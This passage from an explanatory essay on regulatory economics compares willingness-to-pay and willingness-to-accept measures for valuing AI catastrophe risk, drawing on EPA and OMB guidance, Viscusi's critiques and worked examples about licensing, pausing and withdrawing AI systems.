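But the rule helps only once somebody has decided who has the right, as legislators sometimes do. Mondaq's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026) explains that the US Clean Air Act directs the Environmental Protection Agency to regulate air pollution without weighing industry's costs against the monetary value of better health. Under that law, the public's claim to clean air depends on neither WTP nor WTA. For catastrophic risk from AI, who has the right is still largely an open question, and sick people could argue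 that nobody has the right to withhold a cure from them.

A right to safety is also worth little to residents if someone else sets the compensation for giving it up. If a court sets it at $3,000, the company pays and releases the model, and each resident receives $9,000 less than the minimum she would have accepted.

### What people experience as a loss

Knetsch and his co-authors would look at what residents regard as normal instead of who holds the right. These can differ if, for example, a company has run an unlicensed system for ten years and its neighbours have grown used to the danger. The neighbours still have a right to be rid of the danger, so under the entitlement rule their safety is worth $12,000. But they would experience removing the danger as a gain, so under the reference-state rule their safety is worth $3,000.

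The argument for following people's experience is that the analysis is meant to respect their preferences. *Guidelines for Preparing Economic Analyses* (EPA, 2024) bases valuation on consumer sovereignty, the principle that values should respect the preferences of the people affected, not the analyst's. If a new danger really hurts people more than an equal cut in danger helps them, an analyst who values both at WTP overrides their preferences.

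A company can change what people regard as normal. Residents would block the $8,000 release if the company asked them beforehand. If it releases the model without asking and they get used to the risk, they would pay only $3,000 to end it, so the model stays. The rule therefore rewards whoever acts first. A regulator could remove this incentive by always valuing safety relative to conditions before the release. But that would ignore what people now regard as normal and in effect give the public a right to the earlier level of safety.

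### Erring on the low side

The best-known case for always using WTP comes from assessing oil spill damage. After the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground off Alaska in 1989, the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) had to write rules for such assessments. It asked a panel led by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow whether contingent valuation could measure the harm to people who would never visit the shore. Contingent valuation surveys people about what they would pay or accept in a described situation.

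The panel reported in 1993 that the method could produce useful estimates under strict conditions. One condition was to ask for WTP instead of the compensation people would require (WTA), because WTP is the conservative choice. The panel advised this even though the public already had a clean shore before a spill, so WTA would normally be the right measure based on both entitlement and reference state. Another condition was to phrase the question as a vote on whether to pay a stated amount.

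WTP has advantages over WTA as a measurement. It cannot exceed what people have, and it depends much less on how analysts treat refusals and what they assume about risk aversion.

However, a low estimate is cautious only if overestimating the harm is the worse mistake. It protects a defendant in court from paying for harm that respondents have exaggerated, but in a licensing decision it exposes the public to danger. If the release costs residents $12,000 each, an analyst who values their loss at $3,000 will approve a project that earns the company $8,000 per resident, which is $4,000 less than each resident loses. A regulator who feared a catastrophe more than a missed benefit would have to use WTA to be cautious in the ordinary sense.

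### One value for both directions

Some economists object to WTA itself, not just to the difficulty of measuring it. The most direct official advice of this kind is in *Viscusi Circular A-4 Peer Review Comments and Guidance for Future Revisions* (Viscusi 2025). Viscusi, who co-wrote both the household-chemicals survey and the wage study, argues that neither income effects nor any other account of rational behaviour can explain the high WTA values that researchers find. He concludes that the White House office that reviews regulations should insist on WTP unless an agency can show that its WTA figures are valid.

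The strongest reason to use one value is that using two can leave people in more danger. Suppose an existing AI system carries a 4 in 1,000 risk of catastrophe, and a replacement would remove that risk but introduce a different risk of 2 in 1,000. An analyst who values each 1 in 1,000 removed at $3,000 and each 1 in 1,000 added at $12,000 counts a gain of $12,000 and a loss of $24,000. She rejects the replacement even though it would halve the total risk, whereas she would accept it if she used any single value.

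Viscusi's argument is less convincing when the risk is large. In the worked example, the income effect alone produced a large gap between WTP and WTA for a 10% risk of extinction, although the person was neither loss-averse nor mistaken. A regulator who used her WTP to value both reductions and increases in risk would accept the risk on her behalf for less than a fifth of the compensation she would require.

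Even if the gap is an error, the error could lie in either figure. In the formula for loss aversion, an underlying value of $6,000 and a loss weight of 2 on both sides of the trade produce the $3,000 and $12,000 figures. If people treat only the loss of safety as a loss, the underlying value is $3,000. If they treat only the payment as a loss, it is $12,000, and the symmetry rule would block the release. The most direct way to find the underlying value is to ask a group with no starting point, like the choosers in the mug experiments.

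Viscusi would also require evidence of irrational behaviour to pass a "behavioral transfer test", which he devised with the economist Ted Gayer. Among other things, analysts would check whether a study matches the policy's stakes and opportunities for learning, whether the participants resemble the people affected and understand what they are valuing, and whether they had a real incentive. Experiments with $6 mugs clearly fail this test for AI catastrophe, and so do surveys without real payments. But no WTP study has offered people a real chance to avoid human extinction either, so the test, applied evenly, casts doubt on both measures and gives no reason to prefer WTP.

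### What official guidance recommends

Circular A-4, the US Office of Management and Budget's guide to analyzing federal regulations, was first issued in 2003. According to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, a 2023 revision applied to proposed rules from March 2024 until the office rescinded it in February 2025 and reinstated the original. The 2003 version therefore applies in 2026.

According to the 2003 text, WTP is generally the most appropriate measure and is easier to obtain, but WTA can also be valid, and the two can differ widely even when income effects are small. The draft of the 2023 revision repeatedly presented them as equally good choices. Viscusi criticized this and says the final version changed little from the draft. The return to the 2003 text therefore moved US practice back toward WTP without forbidding WTA.

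EPA also prefers WTP in its guidelines, but it uses the term for both measures to keep the presentation simple. A reader who finds "WTP" in an analysis that follows the guidelines has to check the original study to learn whether people were asked what they would pay or what they would accept. EPA acknowledges that the choice between the measures may be associated with property rights. It says economists expect the difference between them to be negligible when the sums are small relative to household wealth and the good has substitutes. An AI catastrophe meets neither condition, so EPA's reason for ignoring the difference does not apply.

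The UK Treasury's Green Book, which covers public spending as well as regulation, lists both WTP and WTA as ways to value things that have no market price. For small changes in the risk of death, the British government uses a value based on WTP. In practice, British and American analysts usually follow the symmetry rule, applying one standard value per death avoided whether a policy raises or lowers the risk.

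In a rule on gas turbines published on January 15, 2026, EPA said it would stop putting a monetary value on the health benefits of cutting air pollution while it considered other methods, Mondaq reports. EPA said the figures looked more certain than the evidence justified. It would still estimate the cut in emissions.

The chance of an AI catastrophe is far more uncertain than the harm from air pollution, so a regulator could use the same reasoning to leave it out. EPA's own guidelines warn that leaving an effect unquantified gives it a weight of zero in the total, which is seldom the best estimate even when the effect is highly uncertain. The choice between $3,000 and $12,000 is debatable, but both are far above zero.

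### When somebody refuses

EPA says analysts typically calculate a national total by multiplying the value for an average person by the number of people exposed. This is impossible with WTA if even one person refuses every amount offered.

In a hypothetical town of 1,000 people, the company can again offer $8,000 a person, or $8 million in total. Six hundred residents would accept the risk for $5,000 each, 399 would demand $20,000 each, and one would refuse any sum.

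| Method | Result | Release |
|---|---|---|
| Add up everyone's WTA | Infinite | Blocked |
| Leave out the refusal and add up the rest | $10.98 million | Blocked |
| Multiply the median WTA by 1,000 | $5 million | Goes ahead |
| Majority vote on a payment of $8,000 each | 600 in favor | Goes ahead |
| Two-thirds vote on the same payment | 600 in favor, 667 needed | Blocked |

Adding up everyone's WTA gives each resident a veto. If the one holdout would refuse any payment for any added risk, the town could never approve anything that increased its risk, however small the increase or large the benefit.

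The median and the majority vote give the same result because a majority will accept $8,000 whenever the median person would accept less. Neither reflects how strongly people object. In this town, the 600 supporters would each receive $3,000 more than they needed, a total gain of $1.8 million, but the 399 others would each receive $12,000 less than they needed, a total loss of about $4.8 million before counting the person who refused.

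A higher voting threshold gives more weight to objectors. In effect, it replaces the median demand with a higher one, or with the highest if the vote must be unanimous. No formula can determine the right threshold, but a vote makes the choice visible. An analyst who caps refusals at $20,000 or $1 million makes a similar choice, but few people will notice it in a spreadsheet.

With WTP, the total is always finite. If the person who refuses could raise $500,000 and everyone else would pay $3,000 each, the total is about $3.5 million, and the release goes ahead. But the weight of her objection then depends on her wealth. If she could raise only $20,000, the total would be about $3 million, although she objects just as much.

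For a danger that everyone must share, a vote on a specific proposal is more informative than a total of the amounts individuals would pay or accept. A vote also lets people consider their neighbours' safety. As with survey averages, the result should appear with the share of people who would refuse any payment. If that share is more than half, no payment can win the vote. When a proposal wins 60% of the vote, the result means something different if the other 40% want more money than if they reject the trade altogether.

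### Five decisions about AI

The table applies the rules to five decisions. It assumes that the public has the right to be free of the risk and that the single value under the symmetry rule is $6,000. It leaves out refusals.

| Decision | Entitlement | Reference state | Caution | Symmetry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fund safety research | Fund | Fund | Fund | Fund |
| License a more dangerous model | Refuse | Refuse | License | License |
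| Pause development under way | Pause | Continue, if people expect the model | Continue | Continue |
| Withdraw a service in use | Withdraw | Keep, if people knew the risk | Withdraw | Withdraw |
| Expose people abroad | Refuse | Refuse | License only if they do not count | License only if they do not count |

**Funding safety research.** Suppose a research programme costs $1,000 per resident and would remove the added risk. Residents would pay $3,000 for that, so the benefits exceed the cost even at the lowest valuation. If WTP is proportional to the cut in risk, the programme is still worthwhile if it removes at least a third of the added risk. WTP suits this question because taxpayers would be buying extra safety with their own money. The choice of rule matters only for more expensive programmes and for deciding who should pay. If the public has a right to be free of the risk, the developers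 who create it should pay.

**Licensing a more dangerous model.** In the original example, the release brings the company $8,000 per resident. An analyst who uses the WTA of $12,000 refuses the licence, and one who uses $3,000 or $6,000 grants it. WTA suits this case better because the danger is new and somebody is proposing to impose it. The caution rule was designed for a different purpose, and the symmetry rule depends on the gap being an error, which nobody has shown for AI. But researchers know least about WTA, so a regulator should publish both WTP and WTA and, if the benefit lies between them, say that the decision depends on who has the right.

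**Pausing development already under way.** Suppose the company is already building the same model, and a pause would remove the risk but cost $8,000 per resident. Under the entitlement and symmetry rules, this is the same decision as before, because neither rule depends on whether work has begun. Under the reference-state rule, the decision can be reversed. People who have come to expect the model, with its benefits and its danger, would experience the pause as a gain in safety worth $3,000, less than the pause would cost.

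An analyst also has to decide what would happen without a pause. Viscusi recommends using the status quo as the baseline unless there is credible evidence of a different future. For AI, the status quo could mean either the models people have today or continued development of more powerful ones. Announced investments are evidence for the second reading, but planning to build a model does not give a company the right to build it. If the law has not settled who holds that right, the fairest approach is to value a pause the same way as a licence for the same model. Otherwise companies would have a reason to start work before anyone could object.

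**Withdrawing a service people already use.** People who depend on an AI service may value it very differently from people who have never had it. Suppose each resident would pay $2,000 for access but demand $8,000 to give it up, and the service carries the same added risk as before. Under the reference-state rule, an analyst compares an $8,000 loss with a $3,000 gain in safety and keeps the service. Under the caution rule, she compares $2,000 with $3,000 and withdraws it. She also withdraws it if she uses a single value for each, such as $4,000 for the service and $6,000 for safety. If she gives the public a right to safety, she withdraws it even if users also have a right to the service, because the $12,000 each resident would demand to accept the risk is more than the $8,000 each would demand to give up the service.

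The reference-state rule supports valuing a popular service by WTA and its safety by WTP only if users knew about the danger and had come to regard it as normal. If tests reveal a risk that nobody suspected, users may already be attached to the service, but they never got used to the risk. Losing the service and bearing the risk are then both losses from what they thought they had, and the comparison is again $8,000 against $12,000. An analyst should therefore find out what users believed about the risk before applying the rule.

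When AI exposes people in other countries to catastrophe risk but gives them almost none of the benefit, whether they are counted matters more than the choice between WTP and WTA. *Advice on Guidance*, another review of the draft circular, recommends that the main analysis of a US regulation cover only citizens and residents within the country's borders. Viscusi also wants domestic benefits to come first, but he supports reporting global ones when they are relevant, as with climate change. He would count Americans' concern for people elsewhere as a domestic benefit, along with any action other countries take in return.

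At a WTP of $3,000, the release leaves a surplus of $5,000 per US resident. But there are about 23 people abroad for every US resident, so the release does more harm than good if each of them loses more than about $220. Analysts often assign lower values to risks in poorer countries, as EPA did when it adjusted the value of deaths abroad for income in its 2022 work on carbon emissions. Even if everyone abroad had a tenth of an American's income and would pay only $300 to avoid the risk, the total loss abroad would be $6,900 per American, which still exceeds the $5,000 surplus.

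These people have not agreed to the risk and cannot vote on it, so an entitlement to safety is easier to defend for them than for the company's own customers. A government that cares only about its own residents still has a reason to consider them. Suppose three countries of equal size each approve such a model because each counts only the risk from its own model. Every resident gains $8,000 from her country's model but bears the risk from all three, a combined loss of about $9,000 to her even when valued at WTP. All three countries would be better off if none released its model. *Advice on Guidance* accepts that Americans may be willing to pay to make an international agreement more likely, but warns that the value depends on uncertain negotiations and on whether other countries comply.
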